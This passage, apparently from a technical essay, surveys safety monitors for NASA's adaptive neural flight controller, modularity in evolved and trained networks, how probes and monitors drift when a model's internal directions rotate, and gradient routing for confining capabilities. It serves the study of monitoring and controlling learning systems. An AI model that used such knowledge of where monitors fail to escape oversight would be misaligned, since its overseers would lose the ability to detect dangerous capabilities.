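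The engineers then added a monitor, called a floating limiter, to the network's signal. It places a window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change at full speed. The window follows the command slowly, so a command that keeps moving quickly in one direction reaches the edge. The limiter then holds the command to the window's speed and stops the learning. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the flight computers disengage the network. They also disengage it at once if the command crosses a fixed outer limit. With the floating limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

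A network responding properly to a failure also makes a large, lasting change to its command, so the engineers let the window drift faster after a failure. For the mildest tail failure, the permitted drift in pitch rose from 1 degree per second squared each second to 50 during a three-second transition, and then to 90. The settings depended on the type and size of the failure, which the flight computers had available because they were simulating it, but would not be given in the case of real damage.

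To test the limiter, the engineers simulated a hardover at half-second intervals throughout a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. In one of these cases, with a failure already present, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of its design limit without the floating limiter and stayed below 80 per cent with it. The team did not fly conditions in which the simulated load went over 80 per cent, unless a rerun with a pilot's recorded stick movements brought the load down.

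*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the safeguards that people operated. Engaging the network with a failure selected took as many as 14 switch and button presses, and the control room had to clear and confirm each selection. The pilot had three ways to disengage it. Engineers on the ground could watch the network's weights, and they ran a model that estimated the loads on the aircraft's structure. They had wanted to run this model on board as an automatic monitor, but the flight computer didn't have enough memory. They later concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough, because they kept having to adjust its limits after flights.

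Unlike the probes and internal alarms described earlier, the floating limiter does not need recalibrating when the weights change. A limit on an angular acceleration command means the same thing whatever the network has learned, because the units are physical and the system receiving the command has not changed. Burken and Larson (2009) state in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* that the project's verification relied on limiting the size of the signals from the research computer.

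This protection had drawbacks. Burken and Larson count 14 times that the floating limiter disengaged the network. In slides, Bosworth attributes all the safety disengagements up to that point to pilots flying very aggressively, so at least some of these disengagements were false alarms about the network. The pilot also had to avoid pulling the stick back faster than the window could drift.

A more basic limitation is that the protection depended on a safe fallback. The failures were simulated, so disengaging returned the pilot to a healthy F-15. On an aircraft with real damage, the conventional controller would have to cope with the conditions the network was meant to handle.

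### Monitoring the learning itself

The floating limiter can stop a violent command, but it doesn't show whether the network is learning anything useful. Researchers designed other monitors to check this, covering the network's inputs, learning process and outputs.

For the inputs, Liu and colleagues used a novelty detector based on support vector data description. It finds the smallest sphere that contains a set of normal data, by choosing a centre a and radius R that make R² as small as possible while keeping every data point within R of the centre. A new point z counts as normal if

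|z − a|² ≤ R²

Suppose each data point has two measurements, and the normal points are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The smallest circle around them is centred at (0, 0) and has a radius of 1. The point (0.9, 0.9) is about 1.27 from the centre, so the detector flags it. Separate limits on each measurement would miss it, because both values lie within the range already seen. Real flight data rarely forms a sphere, so the method first transforms the data to let the boundary take other shapes.

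Liu and colleagues built their boundary from 800 data points, covering 40 seconds of normal flight in an F-15 simulator. They then simulated the left stabilator (half of the horizontal tail) sticking at 3 degrees and, separately, the loss of half of the right aileron. The novelty score jumped at each failure and was higher for the aileron damage, which is more serious.

That is a small test, and it doesn't settle what to do when the alarm goes off. Blocking unfamiliar data protects the network from learning nonsense, but the network was installed to learn from unfamiliar data. In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) address part of this problem by using the size and duration of the novelty to distinguish brief disturbances from lasting failures, and training the network only on the failures. This helps with noise and gusts, but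 a faulty sensor can also produce unfamiliar data for a long time.

For the learning process, they used Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is a single number calculated from the state of a system. It must be zero at the desired state, positive at every other state nearby, and never increase as the system runs. If such a function exists, a system that starts near the desired state will stay near it. If the number always decreases when the system is away from the desired state, the system also approaches that state. The height of a ball in a bowl with friction is a rough analogy.

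Consider a controller that multiplies its error e by (1 − c) at each step, and let V be the squared error. One step changes V by

ΔV = (1 − c)²e² − e² = c(c − 2)e²

This is negative only when c lies between 0 and 2. With c = 0.5, each step halves the error, so an error of 1 becomes 0.5, then 0.25, and V falls to a quarter of its previous value. With c = 2.5, the controller overcorrects, and the error goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25, changing sign and growing by half at every step, while V more than doubles. At exactly c = 2, the error alternates between 1 and −1 forever, which satisfies the weaker definition of stability even though the error never shrinks.

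An engineer can use such a function in advance to prove that a design is stable, or calculate it during operation and raise an alarm if it rises. Liu and colleagues took the second approach with the first-generation network, tracking four "Lyapunov-like" functions that compared distances inside the network with distances in the data it was learning. All four stayed low in normal flight and spiked when a failure occurred. With the stuck stabilator, they fell close to zero within about 50 data points, or two and a half seconds, but they took longer to settle after the loss of half the aileron.

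These numbers measure how well the network has fitted recent data, not whether the aircraft is safe to fly. A spike appears both when the network is malfunctioning and when it has just begun to work as intended. Only the readings in the seconds after the spike distinguish the two cases, and a pilot may not have time to wait for them. The method also suits only a network that trains on each new data point as it arrives. For a network that trains on stored batches, Liu, Cukic and colleagues instead attached a measure of confidence to each output.

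Gupta, Guenther and colleagues developed a confidence measure for the second-generation network. Their tool estimates a probability distribution for the network's weights and uses it to put an interval around the network's output. In a simulated failure of a canard (a small extra wing ahead of the main one), the interval was narrow before the failure, widened sharply afterwards, and narrowed again as the network adapted. The widening would give a pilot or an automatic system a reason to trust the network less for a while. But the interval comes from a statistical model of the network, and if that model is wrong, the interval can be narrow even when the output is bad.

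Liu and colleagues tested their novelty and stability monitors only in simulation, and Gupta and colleagues' results also come from a simulator. NASA's engineers describe simpler safeguards on the aircraft: the dead zones, the limits on weights, the range of permitted flight conditions, the floating limiter and the pilot's controls.

### What the stability proof covers

Larson and colleagues write that a Lyapunov proof guarantees that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. Burken and Larson write that the project tried to verify stability with Lyapunov methods and that the result "was not conclusive". Both can be true, because a proof about a mathematical design does not automatically apply to an aircraft with dead zones, signal limits and real hydraulics.

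Proofs for this family of controllers usually assume that some fixed set of weights would cancel most of the error in the conditions flown. They also assume that the pilot's commands are bounded, that the control surfaces can deliver what the controller commands, and that the controller has the right sign for each surface's effect. Suppose c in the example above is the product of a gain g, which the engineer chooses, and the strength k of the aircraft's response. With g = 0.5 and k = 1, the error halves at each step. If damage made the response five times as strong, c would be 2.5 and the error would grow. If damage reversed the response, c would be negative and every correction would increase the error. The proof holds for the range of k that the engineer assumed, and unforeseen damage may push k outside that range.

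A proof that errors and weights stay bounded is a weak guarantee, even where its assumptions hold. An aircraft can have bounded error and still rock from side to side by a fixed amount or be exhausting to fly. The problems that appeared in flight were all compatible with bounded errors and weights. The proof also does not cover the load on the airframe, faults in the research computer, or the pilot, who is adapting too. It is a different kind of guarantee from a proof that limits each weight update before it happens.

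### Flights with a frozen tail surface

NASA simulated a jammed tail by holding the left stabilator at a fixed angle. The two stabilators provide most of the F-15's control in pitch and roll. With one frozen, a pitch command produces only half the expected pitching force and a strong unwanted roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the aircraft rolled more than it pitched.

Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is excellent and 10 means loss of control. Ratings of 1 to 3 count as the top level. With no failure present, the F-15 scored 2 or 3. Bomben and colleagues report that the team had been challenged to show that it could improve the rating by one full level with a failure present.

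The pilots' own learning made this harder. When Pilot A first flew with the frozen stabilator and no adaptation, he or she rated it 6 for large corrections and 5 for fine tracking. On a later flight, the pilot rated the same failure 3 for both, which left the network little to improve. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes noticed that the pilot had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. Because these movements linked pitch and roll, they may also have affected what the network learned.

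With adaptation on, the ratings did not consistently improve. Pitch control generally got better. In one of Pilot A's flights, the network cut the unwanted roll from pitch commands by about 30 per cent near the aircraft's natural frequency, and the pilot said the aircraft felt less sluggish and more like it did undamaged. But Pilot B, who had given overall fine-tracking ratings of 4 and 3 without adaptation, now rated sideways fine tracking at 7 in two of the three failure conditions. The aircraft had developed a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses sustain each other.

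Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem by putting the weights recorded in flight into a model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. The main cause was a weight in the pitch network that fed roll commands into pitch. It reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, but it also distorted the roll response. A weight in the roll network could have compensated. In the model, increasing its size from 0.15 to its limit of 0.5 restored a normal roll response. In flight it hardly changed, because even during the oscillation the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, which was meant to prevent the network from learning too much. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommended a smaller dead zone but warned that this could make the network too sensitive.

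The pitch and roll networks had separate weights, so training one could not alter the other through a shared parameter like s in the toy system. They interacted through the aircraft instead, much as the two models in Sculley and colleagues' web page example interacted through users' clicks. Testing each network separately would probably not have revealed the oscillation.

The simulation results had been more encouraging. Burken and colleagues had found that, with a jammed stabilator, adaptation reduced the vertical disturbance during rolls by about 40 per cent. That comparison used prerecorded stick movements, so no pilot was reacting to what the network did.

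Results were equally mixed on a harder task, in which the pilots had to keep a gunsight on a target aircraft in a 3 g turn. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, adaptation improved Pilot A's rating for large corrections from 5 to 3. With the stabilator frozen 2 degrees from that position, Pilot B's pitch ratings got worse with adaptation, going from 2 to 5 for large corrections and from 2.5 to 6 for fine tracking.

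### Flights with a destabilised aircraft

The network did better at restoring stability. The F-15's canards normally turn with the angle of attack, which helps keep the aircraft stable. NASA's engineers applied a multiplier to this movement that they could change in flight. A multiplier of 1 is normal, and lower values, including negative ones, make the aircraft less stable. At −0.5, both pilots found that adaptation helped somewhat in formation flight, though Pilot B rated large corrections slightly worse. The real aircraft was more stable than the engineers' model had predicted, so they extended the range of multipliers to −1.75.

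In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured how close the aircraft came to instability. The gain margin is how much the strength of the feedback would have to change to make the aircraft unstable, and the minus sign means that weaker feedback would cause the instability. The phase margin is how much extra lag, in degrees, the loop could tolerate.

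| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, no adaptation | Gain margin, with adaptation | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, with adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.50 | −5.3 dB | −6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | −3.1 dB | −6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | −2.5 dB | −4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | −1.7 dB | −5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | −0.6 dB | not yet flown | 12.4° | not yet flown |

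At −1.5, the feedback could weaken by only about 18 per cent without adaptation before the aircraft became unstable, compared with about 44 per cent with adaptation. This is the clearest benefit in the flight tests, and it was largest where the aircraft was closest to instability.

These figures describe the aircraft at one moment, because Bosworth calculated the adapted margins with the weights held at their average values during the measurement. But the weights did not settle, especially with the larger failures. At −1.5, the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre without resetting the network. The weights kept changing, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but its margin against feedback that is too strong had shrunk. Bosworth warned that continued adaptation could eventually set off vibrations in the aircraft's structure.

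The learning rule responds to tracking error but doesn't measure the stability margin, so it can keep reducing the margin to reduce the error until the aircraft starts to oscillate. The same tradeoff appears in the Lyapunov example, where raising c from 0.5 to 1 removes the error faster but shortens the distance to instability at c = 2 by a third. Bosworth suggested feeding the stability margin into the learning rule, or letting the reference model adapt so that a damaged aircraft would have a less demanding response to match.

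Weights could drift even when nothing was wrong. In a conference version of their paper, Larson and colleagues include a simulator test with no failure in which four of the yaw network's weights grew throughout. The weights stayed small and had little effect on the aircraft. But a short test cannot show where such weights will end up, so the system has to rely on the limits on the weights and on the network's signal.

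### Recent work on verifying learning controllers

Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, tested a learning controller on a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet. They describe these as the first flights of an online reinforcement learning controller on an aircraft of this category. The controller repeatedly estimates a simple local model of the aircraft from sensor data and uses that model to improve its control rule. Unlike the second-generation F-15 network, it learns an explicit model that engineers can inspect.

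The controller runs in two modes. In sequential learning, it learns the model and freezes it, trains the control rule and freezes that, then flies the test with both fixed. This is close to Drexler's separation of learning from use, but within a single flight. In continuous learning, it spends the first 20 seconds learning only the model, then keeps updating the model and the control rule together.

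Konatala and colleagues note that there is little theory for calculating stability margins in adaptive control, so they searched for failures instead. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far, to look for the combination of modelling errors that made the controller perform worst. The errors included a control surface up to 10 per cent stronger or weaker than expected and a centre of gravity a few centimetres out of place. The researchers then retuned the controller's learning settings for that worst case. Their full procedure repeats this cycle until the search finds no more unacceptable cases. This tests the controller much more thoroughly than flying a few chosen failures, but it covers only the kinds of error the researchers included, and the controller is meant to handle failures that nobody anticipated.

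The researchers set 15 requirements for the controller and reported checking 11. The four they did not check covered turbulence, the speed and accuracy of the controller's response, adaptation to an engine failure, and handling qualities. They also reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in the national airspace. Their study deliberately excluded the interaction between a human pilot and the adaptive controller, which is where problems arose in NASA's flights with the frozen stabilator.

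## Modules that form on their own in evolved and trained networks

NASA's engineers set the boundary around the F-15's neural network. Drexler expected tasks to divide naturally into parts when nobody sets a boundary, but Shah doubted it. Researchers can test this by letting a network adapt to a task without rewarding modularity, then looking for modules. They find some, but the modules depend on the training conditions, and in many networks no neuron belongs to just one module.

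### Goals that change but share their parts

In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved small logic circuits with a genetic algorithm, the kind of search that Konatala and colleagues used on their flight controller. The circuits had four inputs, and one of the goals was

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Circuits that evolved towards this goal alone solved it with tangled wiring. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between this formula and the same one with OR in place of AND. Both goals contain the same two XOR subproblems and differ only in how the answers combine. These runs produced circuits with a separate part for each XOR and another part that combined the results, so a few changes were enough to move from one goal to the other. When the goal stopped changing, the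 circuits lost their modular structure.

A simplified example shows why both things could happen. Suppose one part of a system should report x, and it computes a·x + b·z. If x and z are always equal, any a and b that add up to 1 give the right answer, including a = b = 0.5. If the environment sometimes changes so that z = −x, then a − b must also equal 1, and the only solution that works in both environments is a = 1 and b = 0, which ignores z. Once the environment stops changing, random alterations can bring the unwanted link back without reducing accuracy. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) analyses a model that can be solved exactly, which suggests why varying goals produce modules so quickly.

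The effect appears only when the goal changes at certain rates, and nobody knows how many natural environments change in this piecemeal way. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations with alternating targets in which modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the target changed.

### A cost for each connection

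Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested a rival explanation that doesn't require a changing goal in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. Connections in a brain take material and energy, and limiting them may make a network modular as a side effect.

They measured modularity with a standard score called Q, which is the share of connection weight that falls inside modules minus the share that would fall there by chance. Suppose four nodes form two pairs, with a connection of weight 4 inside each pair and one of weight 1 between the pairs. Counting every connection from both ends gives a total weight of 18, of which 16 is inside the pairs. Half the total would fall there by chance, so Q is 16/18 − 1/2, or 0.39. If the weight of the connection between the pairs rises to 4, Q falls to 16/24 − 1/2, or 0.17.

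Clune and colleagues evolved networks to decide whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image both contained an object. Some populations evolved for performance alone. In others, selection also favoured shorter connections, but only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations with an unchanging goal, the typical modularity score, Q, was 0.18 for performance alone and 0.42 with the connection cost. The score of 0.42 was about equal to the best result from changing goals on this task, and combining changing goals with the connection cost raised it further.

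With a penalty on connections, the left and right inputs, which were the two halves of the problem, fell into different modules in 56 per cent of runs, compared with none without the penalty. The networks with the penalty also performed slightly better, perhaps because they had fewer parameters to get right.

To find out why selecting for performance alone does not produce modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly at almost every combination, including non-modular ones, but the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. Selection for correct answers alone therefore does not favor modular networks over non-modular ones that perform equally well. This also fits Kashtan and Alon's finding that their circuits lost modularity once the goal stayed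 fixed.

When the goal changed from "both halves" to "either half", networks that had evolved with a penalty on connections typically needed 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for networks that had evolved without it. For the reverse change, they needed 12 instead of 222. Clune and colleagues kept the penalty in place after the goal changed, so the comparison doesn't show how long the modules would have lasted without it.

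A high Q does not prove that a task has separate parts. Clune and colleagues found that the connection cost also raised modularity, though by less, on a task that cannot be split because it requires counting pixels across the whole display. In the simplified example above, a cost for each connection would rule out a = b = 0.5 but allow a = 0 and b = 1, which is as sparse as the correct solution but relies on the wrong input. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) that connection costs also lead to modules nested inside larger modules.

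### Whether modules protect old skills

These networks changed only between generations. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, evolved networks that also learned during their simulated lives, which makes them closer to systems that keep learning while they run. A neural network that learns a new task often overwrites the weights it needs for an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ellefsen and colleagues asked whether modularity would reduce it.

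Each simulated animal encountered four foods in summer and four different ones in winter. Half were poisonous, and the animal had to learn which by eating them. A season lasted five days and a life lasted three years, so an animal that remembered last summer's foods did better than one that had to relearn them. The experimenters reassigned the poisons at random for each life so that animals could not evolve to know in advance which foods were poisonous. Some neurons, called neuromodulatory neurons, could turn learning up or down at particular connections.

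Networks that evolved with a connection cost scored 0.94 out of 1, and those without it scored 0.78. The cost also made networks more likely to put the reward and punishment signals in a separate module from the food inputs (31 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent without the cost). When Ellefsen and colleagues made every network forget everything at the end of each season, both groups scored 0.91, so the advantage came from remembering. The networks without a connection cost did better when they were made to forget, which suggests that learning about one season had been interfering with learning about the other.

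Modules alone were not enough. Without neuromodulatory neurons, the networks scored 0.72 with the connection cost and 0.70 without it. A network also needs a way to stop learning in one place while it continues in another, much as holding s fixed in the toy system protected the second task. The experiment also gave summer and winter foods separate inputs, which made them easy to keep apart. Because the connection cost more than halved the number of connections, Ellefsen and colleagues could not rule out that having fewer connections helped, rather than having modules.

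### Clusters in trained networks

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent, usually without a penalty for each connection. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for modules in the weights of such networks. They treated each neuron as a node and the size of each weight as the strength of a connection, then used an algorithm to search for the division into 12 clusters with the least connection between them.

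They scored the result with the normalised cut, or n-cut. For clusters X₁ to X_k,

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the connections that leave cluster i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the total weight attached to the cluster's nodes, so connections inside the cluster count twice. A lower n-cut means the clusters are more cleanly separated. In the example with two pairs, each pair has a volume of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and the connections leaving it have a total weight of 1, so the n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.22. If learning raises the weight between the pairs to 4, each volume becomes 12 and the n-cut rises to 4/12 + 4/12 = 0.67.

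Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads outside it. In the example, that share rises from 11 per cent to 33 per cent.

Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones to see whether training increased clustering. But training also changes the sizes of the weights, and a few very large weights among many small ones can create clusters by accident. So they also compared each trained network with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer, which keeps the sizes but destroys the arrangement. Only a network with a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies has clusters that depend on where the weights are.

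The table gives some of their results. The simple networks and the small convolutional network each have four hidden layers, and all learned to recognise handwritten digits. Pruning here removes the weakest weights until 90 per cent are gone. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and an L1 penalty discourages large weights. The last two networks recognise objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The final column is the n-cut divided by 12.

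| Network | N-cut after training | Average n-cut when shuffled | Share of weight leaving a cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple network | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% |
| Simple network, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% |
| Simple network, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |
| Simple network, L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84% |
| Small convolutional network, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 87% |
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% |
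| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% |

The simple networks started with n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4. Training without a penalty lowered the n-cuts below this range and below those of all 50 shuffled versions of each network. The six ImageNet networks also had lower n-cuts than all or nearly all of their 100 shuffled versions. Most of the small convolutional networks did not have lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions.

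Learning seems to be responsible for the clusters, since training without learning did not produce them. When Filan and colleagues trained simple networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, the networks learned nothing and became no more clustered. When they used only 3,000 images and trained for longer, the networks without dropout memorised all the labels and became about as clustered as those trained on real images.

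These results support Drexler only weakly. Filan and colleagues' tests show that the clusters are unlikely to be accidental, but don't show that they are well separated. Even in the simple network with the lowest n-cut in the table, about 70 per cent of a typical cluster's connection weight leads outside it, so the clusters are far less isolated than Simon's insulated rooms. Inception-V3's clusters are much better separated, but those in its shuffled versions are almost as well separated, and Filan and colleagues attribute this to the modular layout its designers gave it.

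The evidence for connection costs is also mixed. An L1 penalty, which is a kind of connection cost, left the simple networks far less clustered than random arrangements of the same weights. Pruning helped in the simple networks but not in the small convolutional ones. Filan and colleagues had more success when they started training from weights that already favoured 10 arbitrary groups of neurons. After ordinary training on the digits, these simple networks had an n-cut of 8.72, compared with 10.02 from a normal start, and were just as accurate. Modules that a developer puts in place can thus survive training at least in part, and some later methods also assign each module a job.

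### Whether a cluster has a job

The n-cut uses only the weights, so it cannot show what a cluster does. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped neurons by function in two ways, by how similarly they responded to changes in the input and by how similarly they affected the output. Each method gave fairly consistent groups, but the groups differed between methods. An engineer monitoring a network who labels a group by what activates it may therefore be wrong about what it affects.

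Switching neurons off is a more direct test. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) did this to Mistral 7B, a language model that uses the transformer design behind today's chatbots. For each kind of text, they found the neurons that were unusually active on it and removed enough of them to cut accuracy on that text by about 20 per cent. They then tested the model on the other kinds of text.

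Removing neurons often did the most damage on related subjects. Removing those chosen for medical research papers cut accuracy on professional medicine questions to 65 per cent of its original level, while most unrelated subjects lost little. Other effects had no obvious explanation. Removing the neurons chosen for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44 per cent, while removing those chosen for the proceedings themselves reduced it only to 78 per cent. Removing the neurons chosen for computer code raised the score on abstract algebra to 118 per cent of its original level.

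Pochinkov and colleagues also ran their selection method on an untrained copy of the model with random weights. The neurons it picked for different kinds of text overlapped in a pattern partly similar to the trained model's. Some of the apparent specialisation may therefore come from the texts and the selection method, so an engineer should not treat a list of active neurons as a module without the switching-off test.

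### Modules that no neuron belongs to

All these methods assume that a module is a set of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) dropped this assumption in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. We can picture a network's activations at one layer as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Two abilities might use separate directions in that space even if none of those directions lines up with a neuron's axis.

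Suppose one task needs a quantity p, another needs a quantity q, and two neurons carry p + q and p − q. Later layers recover p as half the sum of the two activations and q as half their difference, so switching off either neuron corrupts both. But an experimenter who knows the arrangement can convert the activations to p and q, set p to zero and convert back. The neurons then carry q and −q, and the second task works normally. The network therefore has a separate module for each task, but the modules lie along directions 45 degrees from the neurons' axes.

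Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity, each of which includes the one before it:

- At the unit level, each function has its own neurons. An experimenter only has to sort the neurons into groups.
- At the orthogonal level, the functions separate after a rotation, as in the example.
- At the linear level, they separate after a transformation that may also stretch and skew the space, within a set bound, as long as it can be reversed.

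For instance, if one neuron carried p + q and a second carried q, the directions for p and q would be 45 degrees apart. No rotation could place both on perpendicular axes, but subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's would recover p.

To find a suitable transformation, Saha and colleagues train it so that one block of the new coordinates is enough to perform task A and another block is enough for task B. A third block holds whatever is left. They then run the network on new trials, set one task's block to zero at every step and measure the loss of accuracy on both tasks. Their score is

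DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

where S₁ and S₂ are the losses on the tasks they meant to damage, and C₁ and C₂ are the losses on the tasks they meant to spare. If removing A's block costs task A 0.6 and task B 0.1, and removing B's block costs task B 0.5 and task A 0.05, the score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Taking the smaller intended loss and the larger unintended one means that both removals have to be selective. This is the functional modularity defined at the start, applied to directions instead of parts.

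The tested networks each had 256 neurons and had learned 11 simple tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Networks with the softplus activation function, a smooth curve that turns negative inputs into values near zero, separated these tasks well at the level of individual neurons, with a score of 0.59. Networks with another common function, tanh, scored 0.00 at that level, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a linear transformation. An engineer inspecting the tanh networks neuron by neuron would have concluded that they had no modules.

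A flexible enough transformation might create a separation that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues checked this on networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a display. The learned transformations scored 0.26 on average, while random transformations with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 and transformations trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. When one task needed everything another did plus some memory, so the two shouldn't separate, the best score was 0.05. Drexler was right that unrelated tasks can use separate machinery inside a network trained as a whole, but these results don't support the idea that every pair of abilities separates.

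The evidence for larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues separated content from artistic style in image models, and grammar from meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Regrouping neurons worked much less well than a rotation or linear transformation in both cases. However, they checked only whether similar items ended up near one another in each block, and didn't remove a block to see which ability failed. Pochinkov and colleagues did remove parts of a much larger transformer, but only whole neurons. The mixed damage they saw could mean that the abilities overlap, or that they are separate in directions that cut across the neurons. Distinguishing between these explanations would require removing blocks identified by a rotation or linear transformation.

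### Following a module as the network changes

If a module exists only in transformed coordinates, an engineer has no connection to cut and no single place to attach a sensor. A monitor has to calculate the module's activity from all the neurons in the layer, using the transformation the engineer found. This is feasible because it takes one matrix multiplication. Saha and colleagues point out that the transformation also allows targeted intervention on one computation. But the engineer's matrix now partly defines the module's boundary, and training does not update that matrix when it changes the network.

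Suppose a monitor reads p along one axis, and q lies along a perpendicular axis. An update rotates both by an angle θ, and the later layers adjust so that the network's behaviour stays the same. The old monitor now reads

p·cos θ + q·sin θ

After a rotation of 15 degrees, the monitor reads 97 per cent of p plus 26 per cent of q. At 60 degrees, it reads 50 per cent of p plus 87 per cent of q. The modules are as separate as before, but the monitor no longer reads them separately, which is one reason probes can fail on an updated model.

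Finding a direction that predicts something also does not show that the network relies on it. In the networks that judged motion or colour, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that predicted almost perfectly which of the two the network was supposed to judge. Removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A monitor could read the instruction from that direction, but blocking that direction would not stop the network from following the instruction. An update could also change how the network uses the instruction without changing what the monitor reads.

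How far the coordinates move in practice seems to depend on the training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) studies Pythia-70m, a small language model with saved copies from many stages of its training. McCann built a dictionary of directions from the copy at step 3,000 and used it to reconstruct the activations at step 143,000. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is the score for always guessing the average, the old dictionary scored −0.86. Fitting a single rotation between the two copies raised the score to 0.73, which indicates that much of the structure had survived but rotated. Fitting the rotation requires activations from both copies on the same inputs, so a developer must keep the old model to do this. The score measures only how well the dictionary reconstructs activations, not whether each direction still has the same function.

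Changes after the main training can be much smaller. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) tracked the average direction of the activations for each of many concepts. Initial training of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, reorganised these directions throughout the network, while later reinforcement learning on already trained models made small, local changes. In one late layer, the reported directions had turned by about 11 to 15 degrees by the end. This is only partly reassuring, because the regions fitted to different visual concepts overlapped almost completely. A direction that many concepts share could stay still while the differences between those concepts moved.

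Other measurements track the directions in which a network's activations vary most, whatever their function. *ZO-Act* (2026) found that the main direction in three layers of Llama-3-8B, a language model, hardly changed over three rounds of fine-tuning on a small reasoning task. *OASIS* (2026) found that the main directions kept drifting throughout training. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalised rotation of the main directions in the weights, which also kept the model's activations closer to those of the original. Developers may therefore be able to keep a model's main directions steadier during an update, but a dangerous ability need not lie along them.

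None of these studies followed modules that had passed a removal test, and Saha and colleagues list how such modules change during training as an open question. Their method could be extended to answer it. A researcher would find the transformation for one version of a model, train the model further, and repeat the removal test with both the old transformation and a newly fitted one. If only the new one separated the tasks, the module would have moved. If neither did, the tasks would probably have merged, and recalibrating the monitor would not restore the boundary. However, the search could also have missed a transformation that still separates the tasks.

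## Gradient routing: placing a capability in a chosen part of a network

In gradient routing, engineers choose a module's location before training starts. Saha and colleagues had to search for modules after training, and many of those they found did not line up with neurons. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as a way to control which parts of a network learn from which data. For example, an engineer might let text about viruses update only one small group of neurons, then monitor that group while the model runs, or delete it.

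### One masked step

The gradient in gradient descent is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the error on an example rises as that weight increases. A mask is a second list, usually of zeros and ones, that multiplies the gradient before the weights change:

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

Suppose a network has weights (1, 1) and an example gives the gradient (0.4, 0.6). With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are (0.8, 0.7) without a mask and (1, 0.7) with the mask (0, 1). The mask stops this example from changing the first weight, although that weight still helps compute the network's answer. The next example can have a different mask, so it may change the first weight.

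Holding s fixed in the toy system had the same effect, but a mask can hold a weight fixed for some data and let it change for the rest. Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to the activations of a few layers, which stops the gradient from flowing back through the chosen neurons. Some later versions mask the weights' own gradients, as in this example.

### Three experiments

The first experiment used a network that compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Digits 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. To check the split, Cloud and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the last 16 numbers alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on digits 0 to 4, for which it produced almost the same image every time.

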